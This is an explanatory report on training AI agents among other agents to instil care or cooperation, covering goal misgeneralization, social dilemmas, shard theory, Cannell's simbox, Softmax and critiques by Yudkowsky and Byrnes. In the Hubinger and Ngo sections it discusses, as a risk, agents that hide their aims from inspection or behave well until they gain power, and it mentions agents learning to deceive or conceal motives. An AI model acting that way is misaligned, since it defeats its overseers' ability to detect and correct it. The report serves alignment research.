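# Training AI among other agents as a way to give it prosocial values

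## Reward, values and social dilemmas: the background

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several AI agents at once in an environment where each agent's results depend on what the others do. Engineers use it to build strong game players and teams of machines that coordinate. Some AI safety researchers think it might also lead an AI to care about others, or at least to cooperate dependably. People grow up among other people, and most come to care about at least some of them, so an AI trained among other agents, in games or simulated societies that stand in for a childhood, might do the same. It is hard to settle whether such an agent would have any regard for others or only a strategy that happened to work with its training partners, for reasons that come from machine learning and game theory.

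### What reward does to an agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, its surroundings change, and it sometimes receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent observes. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual aim as the largest expected sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. This discounting matters later in this report because the damage from selfish behaviour tends to arrive late.

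A co-player is any other agent in the same game, whether it helps or competes. When co-players are also learning, their behaviour keeps changing, so the agent has to learn in a changing environment. An agent's training population is all the co-players it meets during training, which might be copies of itself, a few fixed programs, or a large and varied group of agents. Its policy has only had to work with that population. Du and colleagues list cooperation with strangers among the field's main challenges, and they attribute much of the difficulty to providing varied enough co-players during training.

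An agent trained on a reward will not necessarily come to want that reward, or the thing that the reward measures. Here, an agent "wants" something if its behaviour steers towards that thing across many situations, including ones it never met in training. The best-known demonstration comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents jumped and dodged as well as before, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

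The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned exactly the same score on every training level, and training happened to produce an agent that pursued the wrong one. The levels varied in layout, but the coin was always at the end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the problem became much smaller. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that when two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training, an agent may come out of training with its abilities intact but pursuing the unintended goal.

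A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues bears even more directly on cooperation. An agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys even when they no longer led to reward. This could be hopeful, since an agent that learns to help others because helping is rewarded might keep helping when it no longer is. But training could just as well produce an agent that pursues some side feature of helping that nobody had in mind.

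### Social dilemmas

Helping others and helping oneself often coincide, and researchers can learn little about either from a game where they always do. Researchers therefore use social dilemmas, games in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. In the standard case, the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, without talking, and score as follows (row player's points first):

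| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting scores more whatever the other player does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So two players who each care only about their own points will both defect and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

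Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a more exact definition. The four payoffs are R (both cooperate), P (both defect), T (the temptation, for defecting on a cooperator) and S (the "sucker" payoff, for the exploited player). The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and either T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear. The game in the table above meets all these conditions, with both greed and fear present. The condition 2R > T + S ensures that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. With the payoffs in the table, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

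In the stag hunt, players have a reason to defect out of fear but not out of greed. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, and either can settle for a hare alone. In Leibo and colleagues' version, each gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both give up. If only one gives up, that hunter gets 3 and the other gets 0. Cooperating is the best move against a partner who will also cooperate, so a completely selfish hunter will do it if it trusts the other. Cooperation in a stag hunt is therefore evidence that a hunter trusts its partner, but almost no evidence that it cares about its partner.

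In both games, cooperating means choosing one of two actions, whereas keeping a promise or maintaining an irrigation ditch usually takes many actions over time. Leibo and colleagues proposed the sequential social dilemma to close some of that gap. Players move around a simulated world that they see only in part, and they have to learn the long sequences of actions involved in cooperating or defecting. The payoffs of such a game aren't known in advance, so the researchers train some policies that cooperate and some that don't, play them against each other, enter the average scores in a two-by-two table, and check whether the inequalities hold.

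Two games of this kind recur throughout the field, and *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes both. In Cleanup, players earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby and never grow back in a patch that has been stripped bare, so a group that picks as fast as it can soon has nothing left to pick. Each player receives an individual reward, a score for its own apples only, rather than a team reward that everyone shares. In both games the selfish choice brings reward immediately while the harm to the group builds up slowly, which makes the games hard for a learner that discounts future rewards. Hughes and colleagues' ordinary learning agents reached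 poor outcomes in both. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces harder versions of the two games with current language models as the players.

### Cooperation, reciprocity and other-regard

Researchers have not settled on what makes an agent cooperative. *Cooperative Agents*, a unit in the Cooperative AI Foundation's introductory course, describes a formal definition as "tricky" and still a matter of research. Part of the difficulty is that the word covers several different things. From here on, cooperation means behaviour that raises the joint result, whatever the motive. Reciprocity means cooperating only as long as the other agent does. Other-regard means caring about another's welfare for its own sake, so that the agent keeps cooperating even when it gets nothing in return.

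Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma above many times, without knowing when the game will end. One is a copycat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats its partner's previous move. Against a copycat, ten rounds of cooperation earn 30 points and ten rounds of defection earn 14 (5 once, then 1 nine times). Suppose the copycat plays separately with three different agents: a point-seeker that cares only about its own score, another copycat, and a carer that values each of its partner's points at three quarters of one of its own. All three cooperate in every round, so the records of the three games are identical.

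The point-seeker, the copycat and the carer behave differently when the partner changes. With a partner that always cooperates, the point-seeker starts defecting as soon as it notices and collects 5 a round, while the copycat and the carer keep cooperating. (The carer values mutual cooperation at 3 + 2.25 = 5.25, slightly more than the 5 it could get by defecting.) With a partner that always defects, the point-seeker and the copycat soon defect as well. The carer keeps cooperating and scores nothing, because it values the partner's 5 points at 3.75 and mutual defection at only 1.75. This is a pure form of other-regard, and it isn't clear that anyone would want to deploy it. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that most people and companies would prefer an assistant that protects their interests. Real care could also include some self-protection, so an agent that stops helping a cheat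 may still care about others.

Persistent cooperation isn't proof of care either. An agent that met only cooperators in training may keep cooperating with a defector because it never learned to do anything else, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the right. Good results for the group are even weaker evidence. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier findings from a version of Harvest where players can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival from play. Late in training, the agents use the beam to keep the number of active pickers down, and the apples last. Someone who looked only at the orchard would conclude that the agents had learned to share, but none of them had held back.

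### Shard theory and the choice of training environment

In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward shard theory, an influential guess about where values come from, mainly as an account of human beings. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", which reward forms by strengthening whatever the person was thinking and doing when it arrived. When a friend smiles, for example, the brain's reward circuitry fires, and the thoughts that led there ("I'll tell that joke", "I'll go and see her") grow stronger and spread to similar occasions. Enough such events leave a lasting pull towards the friend. This pull, called a shard, becomes active in situations like the ones that formed it and competes with other shards over what to do next. On this view, people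 mostly do not end up wanting the reward signal itself. The overview *Shard Theory* extends the account to artificial neural networks and predicts that simple agents will come to value many of the things that regularly accompanied reward in training. It describes a research programme whose experiments had yet to be done and which, on priors, would probably not work out.

If something like this is right, what an agent comes to value depends partly on the reward rule and partly on what the agent was attending to and doing when the reward came. The training environment determines the second part. An apple is worth one point whether the agent got it by clearing waste for the group or by knocking a rival out of the orchard, but the reward strengthens different behaviour in each case.

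Leibo and colleagues' experiments with an apple-picking game called Gathering show how much the environment alone can change behaviour. Two players each earn a point per apple, and two hits from a beam remove the other player for a time. Hitting a rival earns nothing. The researchers kept that reward rule and changed how fast apples grew back and how long a removed player stayed out. After 40 million training steps, agents trained with scarce apples or long removals used the beam heavily, much more than those trained with plentiful apples and short removals. Where apples returned faster than one player could pick them, there was nothing to gain by removing the other, so agents could learn to use the beam less without any regard for the other player.

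CoinRun supports the same point even for readers who doubt shard theory. If helping others always went together with the agent's own reward in training, the training doesn't determine which of the two the agent learned to pursue. The obvious remedy is to include some situations where helping and reward don't go together, like the 2% of CoinRun levels where the coin was not in its usual place. But the coin gave a reward wherever it was, so those levels strengthened the intended behaviour. In a social dilemma with individual rewards, the agent would get nothing for helping in such situations, so training on them will tend to weaken the helping. Designers would have to change what they reward, or find some way for helping to increase the agent's reward in the end even when it reduces it at first.

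### How language models differ

Most of these agents began as untrained networks, but a language model first learns to predict an enormous quantity of human writing, and rewards come only later, in stages. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) lists the usual order as text prediction, fine-tuning on examples, reward based on human feedback, and then reward for answers that a machine can check. By the time such a model first plays with another agent, it has already learned a great deal about friendship, betrayal and fair dealing, and very likely about the prisoner's dilemma itself. The dispositions it picks up this way are its pretrained prior.

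Brown and Young's own experiments give some reason to think that early training has lasting effects. They trained small networks to seek one kind of coloured shape in a maze, then trained most of them again on another, producing 108 agents in all. After the second round, the agents were still drawn to features of the first goal, even when those features had nothing to do with the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents gave much less weight to whatever was new in the second. These were toy networks in eight-by-eight mazes, and whether anything similar holds for a large language model is a guess. Still, the possibility means that when a language model cooperates after training with other agents, researchers have to check whether it would have cooperated without that training.

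## The view that growing up among others can produce care

Some researchers hope that multi-agent training can produce care because people came to care for others without anyone designing them to. Most people look after their children and friends, and many will help a stranger. These researchers credit the long prehistory in which people depended on their groups for food and safety, and the childhood that each person still spends among others. If conditions like these made people cooperative, a developer who reproduced them might get a cooperative machine. The idea of raising a machine dates back at least to 1950, when Alan Turing proposed writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it.

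### Imitating the pressures on human ancestors

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) describes one such plan. Developers first use reinforcement learning to train an agent in an environment that rewards cooperation, honesty and corrigibility (accepting human correction, or even helping with it). The aim is to mimic the evolutionary forces that made humans generally cooperative. The environment could also directly reward following human instructions. Developers then examine the finished model with tools that partly reveal its internal workings, and try to provoke it into misbehaving, to catch deception or other dangerous behaviour before anyone uses it. If they find any, they discard the model and start again.

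The plan is attractive because its designers do not have to define cooperation precisely enough to score it. They only need a world in which cooperative agents do better than others. But the result depends on which behaviour wins out in the long run, which Hubinger thinks would be very hard to predict in a world anywhere near as complex as the one human ancestors lived in. He also warns that an agent that follows human instructions might do so only because it expects to gain resources that way. Even if researchers worked out what made humans cooperative, they might get agents that cooperate with each other but not with people, much as people might not cooperate with very different aliens. He thinks the final inspection could plausibly catch an agent that had learned a simple substitute for the intended goal, as the CoinRun agent did, but probably not one that was actively hiding its aims.

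Hubinger refers readers to Richard Ngo's *Multi-agent safety* (2020), which argues more fully that the other agents matter more than the reward. Ngo supposes that developers reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities, by putting many agents in a rich simulated world where each agent's progress makes the problems harder for the rest. If the agents are rewarded for gathering virtual food, they might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions to get more of it. The reward covers only food, so the pressure to learn everything else comes from the competition. Ngo therefore expects the designers' choice of reward to have little effect on most of the agents' behaviour.

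Ngo compares this with human history. Over a very long time, evolution gave people general skills, such as abstract thought and an understanding of what others think and want, along with lasting motives. A few years of learning are then enough to prepare someone for a modern job, but they don't remove those motives. An AI raised among others might likewise keep whatever motives it developed during its long upbringing. That would be good if it had come to care about others, but Ngo's example is an agent that has learned to amass resources because that was always useful. Developers then train it briefly to run a company without hoarding anything for itself. It could lose its old goal, or it could realise that the best way to reach that goal is to behave well until it has more power. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes only one extra inference, while the first would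 undo a goal that training had strengthened for a very long time.

So he wants to intervene during the upbringing, although he hopes to instil obedience to humans rather than care for them. Humans, or characters representing them, would give instructions inside the simulated world, with a large reward for obeying and a large penalty for disobeying. The instructions should often go against what the agents already want, so that obedience and self-interest call for different actions. This is the CoinRun remedy, except that the designers reward the behaviour they want even when it conflicts with the agent's other interests.

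One reader of the post suggested that the agents would learn only that obeying keeps them alive and supplied, which is the same shortcut that the company-running agent took. Ngo replied that lessons in obedience could start early, perhaps a fifth of the way through training instead of at the very end, and could counter whatever motives the agents had by then. Another reader pointed out that if the agents obey a voice from the sky, one of them could get food by climbing a tree and shouting for it. The agents would then learn to distrust any instruction that didn't match the usual format exactly.

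By January 2021, in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, Ngo called multi-agent training one of the most dangerous ways to build AGI. He argued that competition with other people plausibly drove much of the human talent for deception and manipulation and much of the human desire for power. His work therefore supports the hopeful view only on the point that the agents it trains with can shape an agent's deepest motives. Neither he nor Hubinger supplies the details that would determine whether those motives would be good.

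### Cannell's simulated society

Jacob Cannell (2022) expects advanced AI to resemble the brain. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, he proposes loosely copying the way self-interested animals evolved to love one another. The post is often called "LOVE in a simbox", after the acronym in its title. "Simbox" is his word for a simulated world in which developers can safely raise and test agents.

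Cannell's agents start out selfish. Their first goal is empowerment, which is roughly having as much influence as possible over their own future. Researchers often measure it as the mutual information between an agent's actions and what happens next, which is how much knowing the agent's actions reduces uncertainty about the future. An agent in a room with four doors to four different places can bring about four outcomes, so it has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If all four doors open onto the same corridor, its choice makes no difference and its empowerment is zero. Cannell uses the word broadly, to include curiosity and other drives towards self-improvement. He thinks any very capable learner needs something of the kind, because rewards from the outside world are too rare to teach complicated behaviour. He thinks evolution relied on it for the same reason. Animals have offspring late in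 life, but the early steps towards having them are much the same as the early steps towards almost any other goal.

While an agent pursues empowerment, it also cooperates and competes with others, and to do either well it must predict their feelings, intentions and plans. Cannell argues that it will therefore build internal models of what the others want, even if nobody rewards it for doing so. Learning values in this sense is what "we get for free" from a suitable social environment.

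The next step is to make the agent act on that knowledge for the others' benefit. In Cannell's simplified description, one replaces the agent's own utility function, the measure by which it ranks outcomes, with a weighted average of the utility functions it has learned to attribute to others:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the agent's estimate of how good an outcome is for the first of the others, and w₁ is how much that one counts. Cannell would give more weight to agents that are themselves well disposed towards others, and this would protect the carer in the earlier prisoner's dilemma from a constant defector. If the weight it gave its partner's points fell from three quarters to below a quarter as the defections mounted up, the carer would start to defect too. (With a weight of 0.2, cooperating is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 to it, and defecting is worth 1 + 0.2 = 1.2.)

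The hard part is finding the agent's model of others' wishes, because it forms during learning, somewhere among billions of connections, and nobody can know in advance where. Cannell thinks evolution solved the same problem with crude inborn detectors. A newborn's face detector responds to little more than a smiley face, but that is enough to find the far better face-recognising circuits that develop later, because the two tend to fire together. He suggests that simple responses to expressions and tones of voice locate the brain's learned model of other people's feelings in the same way, and that empathy grows from there. As a shortcut, engineers could raise some early agents, search their networks for the circuits that represent what others want, and build those circuits into later agents as the detector. They could also have agents aim at others' empowerment instead of their detailed wishes,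 since someone with more options can satisfy most wishes unaided. Cannell cites a 2021 paper by Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques that tested the empowerment approach in simple environments, though he notes that it avoided the problem of finding the right circuits.

Control then has to pass from the selfish goal to the altruistic one, and Cannell regards timing as the central difficulty. If control passes too early, the agent may learn poorly or never understand others well, and if it passes too late, the agent may become powerful while still selfish.

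Developers use the simbox to test whether all this has worked. Human judges watch the agents and score how altruistic they are, but the scores never reach the agents, so the agents cannot learn to please the judges. Developers run the most promising agent designs through a whole simulated history in which one agent eventually gains enormous power. That agent can bring all the others back to life and give them lasting power, though it would have to die to do so, or it can rule the world for good without them. Developers might also take the other agents out of several such worlds and ask which winner's world they would rather live in.

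This ending is a much better test of whether an agent cares about others than a long record of cooperation. An agent that helps only to get something back later has no reason to choose the first option, because it won't be there to receive anything. The test would fail if the agents suspected what it was or expected a reward in an afterlife, so Cannell spends much of his post designing worlds whose inhabitants have no concept of a computer, whose technology is magic, and whose religions lack a divine judge. Today's leading AI systems are first trained on much of the internet, and it's hard to see how such a system could enter a simbox without already having the idea of a simulation.

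In Cannell's design, growing up in a society gives the agent knowledge of others, which it could use to deceive them as easily as to help them. The care comes from wiring that the engineers add. Without that wiring, the same childhood would produce an agent that understood others very well but still served itself. The society is still necessary because it gives the agent the model of others that the wiring depends on. It would also need to be varied. Cannell estimates that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at once only if the agents shared most of their memory, and he warns that too much sharing produces a hive mind. His post is a design sketch and reports no experiments of his own.

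### Softmax and organic alignment

The company Softmax puts more faith in the group itself. Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin founded it in San Francisco, and the technology publication Core Memory described it at the outset as a ten-person start-up, part research lab and part aspiring business. Its mission statement, *Align to flourish*, defines alignment between individuals as sharing fundamental goals, and organic alignment as individuals who depend on one another also coming to share the goal of the healthy development of the group as a whole.

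The company's favourite example is the body. Liver cells and muscle cells do different jobs, but both serve the survival of the organism. Together they make up a new individual, whose goals are more than the sum of the cells' goals. Softmax finds the same process in animal packs, families and nations. It contrasts this with what it calls hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. In its view, hierarchy works until the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes more likely as the subordinate becomes more intelligent. Control therefore works best while the AI is weak, when people need it least. An organically aligned agent should get better at staying aligned as it becomes more intelligent.

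Softmax runs multi-agent reinforcement learning in simple game-like worlds. It first aims to produce agents that can learn to align with each other in small groups. If that succeeds, each group would act as a single larger agent, and these larger agents would learn to align with one another, until they reached a scale at which they could join with humans in the same way.

However, the example of the body is less clear than it looks. An animal's cells depend on one another, but they also carry nearly identical genes, so a cell that sacrifices itself for the body helps copies of its own genes survive. Biologists often explain cooperation among cells and relatives this way. Kinship plays no part in Softmax's statement, though a designer can imitate it by giving each agent a share of its relatives' reward, as a later section describes. Mutual dependence alone may not change an agent's motives,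 as in the stag hunt.

In *Red Button, Blue Button* (2026), Yatharth Agarwal of Softmax argues for a new kind of training, which he calls Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution. He treats ethics as a technology for living together. In his view, good norms make agents predictable to each other and keep cooperation going when some of them make mistakes or know less than others. Agarwal thinks agents will learn this robustly only in environments where reputation, bargaining and broken trust have real consequences. He hopes for agents that cooperate skilfully and are hard to exploit, which could be very valuable whether or not they care about anyone. He concedes that the record of cooperation in nature and society is "blotted" by cancers, slavery and factory farming, and that agents trained together might get better at defecting and hiding their motives. The essay contains no experiments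 with trained agents.

### What the Alignment League Benchmark measures

Softmax has also built *The Alignment League Benchmark*, a set of games in which agents score points as a team. In the first game, Cogs vs Clips, robots called Cogs run a colony on an asteroid. They gather resources, manage their energy, operate machinery together to produce objects called hearts, and win back facilities that a hostile swarm, the Clips, has taken over. No Cog can do these jobs alone. The Cogs have no language and communicate only through movement and a few emoji, so each must guess what its teammates intend and make its own intentions easy to read.

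Each member of a team receives the same score, so one match doesn't show how much each agent contributed. To separate their contributions, Softmax repeatedly draws teams at random from a population of separately entered agents. Suppose that agent A's teams average 60 points across hundreds of matches and agent B's teams average 50. Both had teammates from the same pool, and differences in teammates' skill even out over that many matches, so A probably adds about ten points more to a team than B does. An agent that works well only with copies of itself would do badly, so the benchmark is a sensible measure of teamwork with unfamiliar partners, which many multi-agent systems lack.

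The game cannot measure care, because under a collective score an agent that wants only the highest score will help its teammates exactly as much as one that cares about them. Teammates also have no reason to betray each other, since no agent can gain points at the team's expense. A game that separated the two motives would need moments when helping a teammate lowered the helper's own score. Whether rewarding a whole team in training makes agents more cooperative is a separate question, which a later section covers. Softmax says it plans to add human players and tests of whether agents can form shared goals and values.

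By late 2026 Softmax listed eight pieces of writing on its website, including two essays from October of that year, one on where trust in AI comes from and one surveying the field of alignment. None is presented as an experiment in its title or description. Softmax may still have results, since its benchmark has its own rankings and the software behind it is open source, and the company also lists a July 2025 talk on how it uses multi-agent learning to evolve cooperation. Its emphasis also seems to have shifted. Its home page, *Train, eval, test, repeat*, now offers leagues of multiplayer games in which people and their coding agents compete and cooperate. Softmax promises there that skills such as negotiation will "carry into the real world", but the page includes no measurements to support this.

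### Other people's reactions as reinforcement

Softmax does not explain what changes inside an agent when it adopts the group's goal as its own. Shard theory offers a possible answer. Many of a child's rewards come from other people, such as a laugh, a hug or a friend's relief at getting back a lost toy. Each reaction is a reinforcement event, meaning that it strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and very often those thoughts were about the other person.

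A girl notices her small brother crying, brings him his blanket and sees him calm down. Her pleasure strengthens the thoughts that led to it: noticing that he was upset, guessing what he wanted and deciding to fetch it. The next week she comforts a classmate with a grazed knee. The details differ, but each time somebody was unhappy and she managed to help. After enough of these occasions she feels a pull towards easing other people's distress, even when nobody will thank her. Once she can plan ahead, the pull influences her plans and gives her a reason to preserve it. She would refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to her brother, because she cares about him now and he would be worse off if she took it.

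To get the same effect in an artificial agent, a designer could try to have its rewards come through other agents. In the orchard game Harvest, apples grow on trees, so an agent is mostly attending to trees when it earns a point. A designer could instead build a world where agents feed each other, and an agent often eats because a companion it has helped gives it food. When it received the reward, the agent would have been keeping track of what its companion needed. If shard theory is right, agents from the two worlds should end up with different values even if they eat the same number of apples. A researcher could test this by putting each kind of agent beside a needy stranger who has nothing to give back.

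The CoinRun problem also arises here. The girl can see her brother's calm face, but she has to infer his welfare. She might grow up valuing calm faces, and then giving him a sweet to quiet him would satisfy her as much as taking him to a doctor. A real childhood corrects some of this, because sweets lead to toothache and a flattered friend eventually finds out that the praise was false. A simple game may contain few such corrections. The agents that feed each other might also learn to help only those who help them in return, which is reciprocity rather than care.

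The story also assumes that her brother's calm pleased the girl from the start. Human infants respond to faces and voices almost from birth, before anyone has taught them much. An untrained network has no such response, so someone would have to give it one.

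## The view that upbringing works only on a mind with social drives

The girl who fetched the blanket was pleased when her brother calmed down, but nothing comparable would happen in an untrained network. Some critics think this difference defeats the idea of raising a kind machine. In their view, a loving home helps make a child kind only because the child already has drives that respond to other people, so a learner without those drives could grow up in the same home and become no kinder.

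### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI safety, made this argument in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title refers to a science fiction show in which a captain captures an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, pries a lever off its bridge and takes it back to his own ship. His ship can then pass through asteroids too, even though he left behind the machinery that the lever controlled. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they propose giving an AI kind but occasionally strict parents. Parenting is the lever, and the machinery is whatever evolution built into the child. People overlook the machinery because nearly every child has it, whereas upbringing varies from home to home.

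His argument comes to roughly this:

1. What an environment does to a learner depends on what the learner can detect and how it is disposed to respond.
2. A kind upbringing tends to produce a kind human because natural selection gave humans that response.
3. An AI will have that response only if its designers put it there.
4. Kindness that depends on upbringing is harder to build than kindness that doesn't.

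If upbringing works only on a mind with social drives, a kind upbringing won't by itself make an AI kind, and designers who knew how to make the upbringing work could have built in kindness directly.

The first premise is hard to deny. Yudkowsky points out that you can't raise a fish as a Mormon or educate a lizard by sending it to college. Even human children don't just copy what is around them. Those who grow up hearing a pidgin, a simplified mix of languages, end up speaking a full language with a grammar the adults never used. Yudkowsky also suspects that people have an inborn tendency to return kindness, which would be reciprocity rather than concern for others for their own sake.

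For the fourth premise he borrows a rule from evolutionary biology, that a conditional trait needs more machinery than a permanent one. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs everything that a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to sense cold and a connection from the sensor to the coat. An onlooker who sees the coat appear when the cold arrives thinks the cold alone produced it. Similarly, he argues, an AI that only maximises the number of paperclips will keep that goal even if it has kind programmers and is raised by loving parents, because nothing in it turns their kindness or love into a new goal.

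The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because Yudkowsky imagined programmers writing each response line by line, and nobody builds neural networks that way. One short learning rule can produce many conditional behaviours. In Gathering, how often agents learned to fire the beam depended on the supply of apples, though nobody had programmed that. A learner with no social drives can therefore respond strongly to its surroundings, and Yudkowsky could accept this. When a reader asked whether a grown AI would depend on the environment that raised it, he agreed, but added that it would do so in the way its programmers had arranged. The agents in Gathering learned whatever brought in apples, as the game's designers had arranged.

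### A rock in a loving family

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has spent years studying the machinery behind social drives. He describes the brain as a reinforcement learner. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides it into a part that starts out random and learns, including the cortex, and a part that genes specify, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. This second part includes the social instincts, which he thinks underlie compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of justice.

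Byrnes argued this point with a writer who had claimed that nurture would matter more than nature for AI. The writer imagined an AI with a human-like childhood, including a loving mother and other children to play with. Byrnes replied that a rock raised in a loving family would just sit there. The writer objected that he was talking about an AI. Byrnes then described a robot that wanders around the house until it finds a chess set and spends the next ten years playing against itself. The family has no effect on this robot's values, even though it is an AI.

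Byrnes also considered a system that learns by predicting what comes next in a video of family life. If the mother says "How are", the system will finish her sentence. It will learn when people tend to say that they are hungry, but it will ignore a hunger signal of its own, because the signal doesn't help it predict the video. Byrnes's complaint was that the writer had never specified what the AI was. An environment can train a system only once somebody decides how its events turn into rewards or errors. Children also mostly play together because they want to, without being forced.

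When pressed, the writer said he meant language models, already trained on internet text, that would learn to be honest because the other models would stop talking to a liar. Byrnes replied that human children don't start by reading the internet, and that much of the effect would now come from imitating human writing. He also doubted that communication leads to kindness, because he had known a couple of sociopaths who communicated more than most people.

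The exchange was partly about the word "childhood," which each man could define as he liked. But Byrnes's demand for a specification is fair, and it applies to the proposals in the previous section. Cannell meets it by naming the circuits his engineers would wire in. Softmax does not meet it in its account of organic alignment, because it never explains what event inside an agent would make the group's goal the agent's own.

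### Whether empathy comes free

Beren Millidge thinks empathy can arise without evolution adding a special drive for it. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), he argues that a brain can't experience the reward for every possible situation, so it learns to estimate rewards and applies its estimates to similar situations. If it represents "I am being hugged" and "she is being hugged" in similar ways, it will assign some of the value of the first to the second, even if all its rewards are selfish. If Millidge is right, empathy should appear in any sufficiently brain-like learner, and upbringing could build on it.

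Byrnes answers him in *Against empathy-by-default* with a comparison between tofu and feta. They look alike, so a child who loves tofu may like the look of feta until the first bite. An adult's opinion of one doesn't affect their opinion of the other, because a brain that can tell two things apart can learn separate values for them. Adults can also tell eating tofu from watching a friend eat it, so by the same reasoning any pleasure in the friend's meal should soon fade.

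A standard learning rule shows how. After each event, the learner moves its estimate V part of the way towards the reward r that it actually received:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Suppose the learning rate α is 0.1 and spillover gives a small child an estimate of 5 for seeing someone else hugged. If watching brings her no reward, the estimate loses a tenth of its value each time, falling to about 0.6 after 20 hugs and almost zero after 50. If instead an inborn drive gives her a reward of 3 whenever somebody she likes looks happy, the estimate settles at 3 and stays there as long as the drive works.

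One reader of the post pointed out that the reward need not come from a social drive. Small children depend on others, and a child who smiles at people or shares with them is more likely to get fed. If kindness brought in food worth 3 on average, the estimate of its value would also settle at 3. Byrnes replied that children drop such lessons when circumstances change. Driving a car was illegal and dangerous for him throughout his childhood, but he started driving without a second thought when he came of age. By the same logic, he argued, people would stop caring about their parents once they could support themselves. The reader answered that kindness is still rewarded in nearly every setting, so adults are right to keep expecting a reward, and that many psychopaths grew up in abusive homes where kindness wasn't rewarded.

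The reader's account may well explain a lot of ordinary good behaviour. But it describes the point-seeker from the first section, which cooperates because cooperating earns it points. Under this account, people would also have no reason to help a stranger who could never help them in return.

Byrnes's argument depends on learning never stopping, which he believes is true of the brain. An AI's learning may stop when its developers release it. The key-collecting agent from the first section kept collecting useless keys because the researchers tested it after training had ended. For the same reason, an AI might stay kind when kindness no longer benefits it, provided that kindness led to reward throughout training and nobody trains it further.

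Byrnes also gives an example of a desire that people protect from unlearning. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug, even though their brains would find it highly rewarding, because they don't want to become addicts. Someone who already cared about others might similarly avoid experiences that would harden them. That could explain how their care persists, but not how they came to care in the first place.

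### Sympathy as a reward

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes gives his own guess about the start, proposing two reward signals. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to see a friend happy and unpleasant to see one suffer. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to be liked and admired. By "reward" he means a signal in the brain, such as the one a hungry mouse gets from eating cheese, and not the cheese itself.

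The signals have to work when the friend is out of sight, or people would stop worrying when they left the room. Byrnes gives the example of a spider. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that has just crawled under the bed. If only the detector produced the bad feeling, a person could learn to feel better by closing their eyes. So he thinks the brain also extends the signal to thoughts, so that thinking about the hidden spider produces real negative reward. In the same way, believing that a distant friend is in pain feels bad.

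Moral principles then develop from these reactions. When people consider whether to prevent suffering in general, some thoughts seem good to them and others bad, and Byrnes attributes much of that to the two social signals. Reflection can extend compassion well beyond its original objects, but it works on feelings people already have.

Sympathy of this kind is far from ideal. If another person's pain is unpleasant to watch, looking away brings relief as surely as helping does. People also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant, or doing fine. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward helps prevent these evasions, because people enjoy imagining that others see them as compassionate. A developer who copied sympathy into a machine might copy the evasions too. Byrnes has also warned of an AI that feels compassion for other AIs and none for humans. An AI raised mainly among other AIs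 would seem especially at risk of this.

The neuroscience in Byrnes's account is still conjecture. He calls the account a sketch, and he has said that scientists have not yet identified the groups of neurons that would mark another person as friend or enemy.

### What newborns show

Studies of very young babies can at least test whether social preferences come before social experience. *Kindness counts*, a University of British Columbia article, reports that five-day-old babies studied by the psychologist Kiley Hamlin and colleagues preferred watching helpful interactions to antisocial ones. Babies of that age sleep most of the time and see poorly at a distance, so Hamlin thinks it very unlikely that they learned the preference entirely from experience, though she says the study doesn't settle whether morality is innate.

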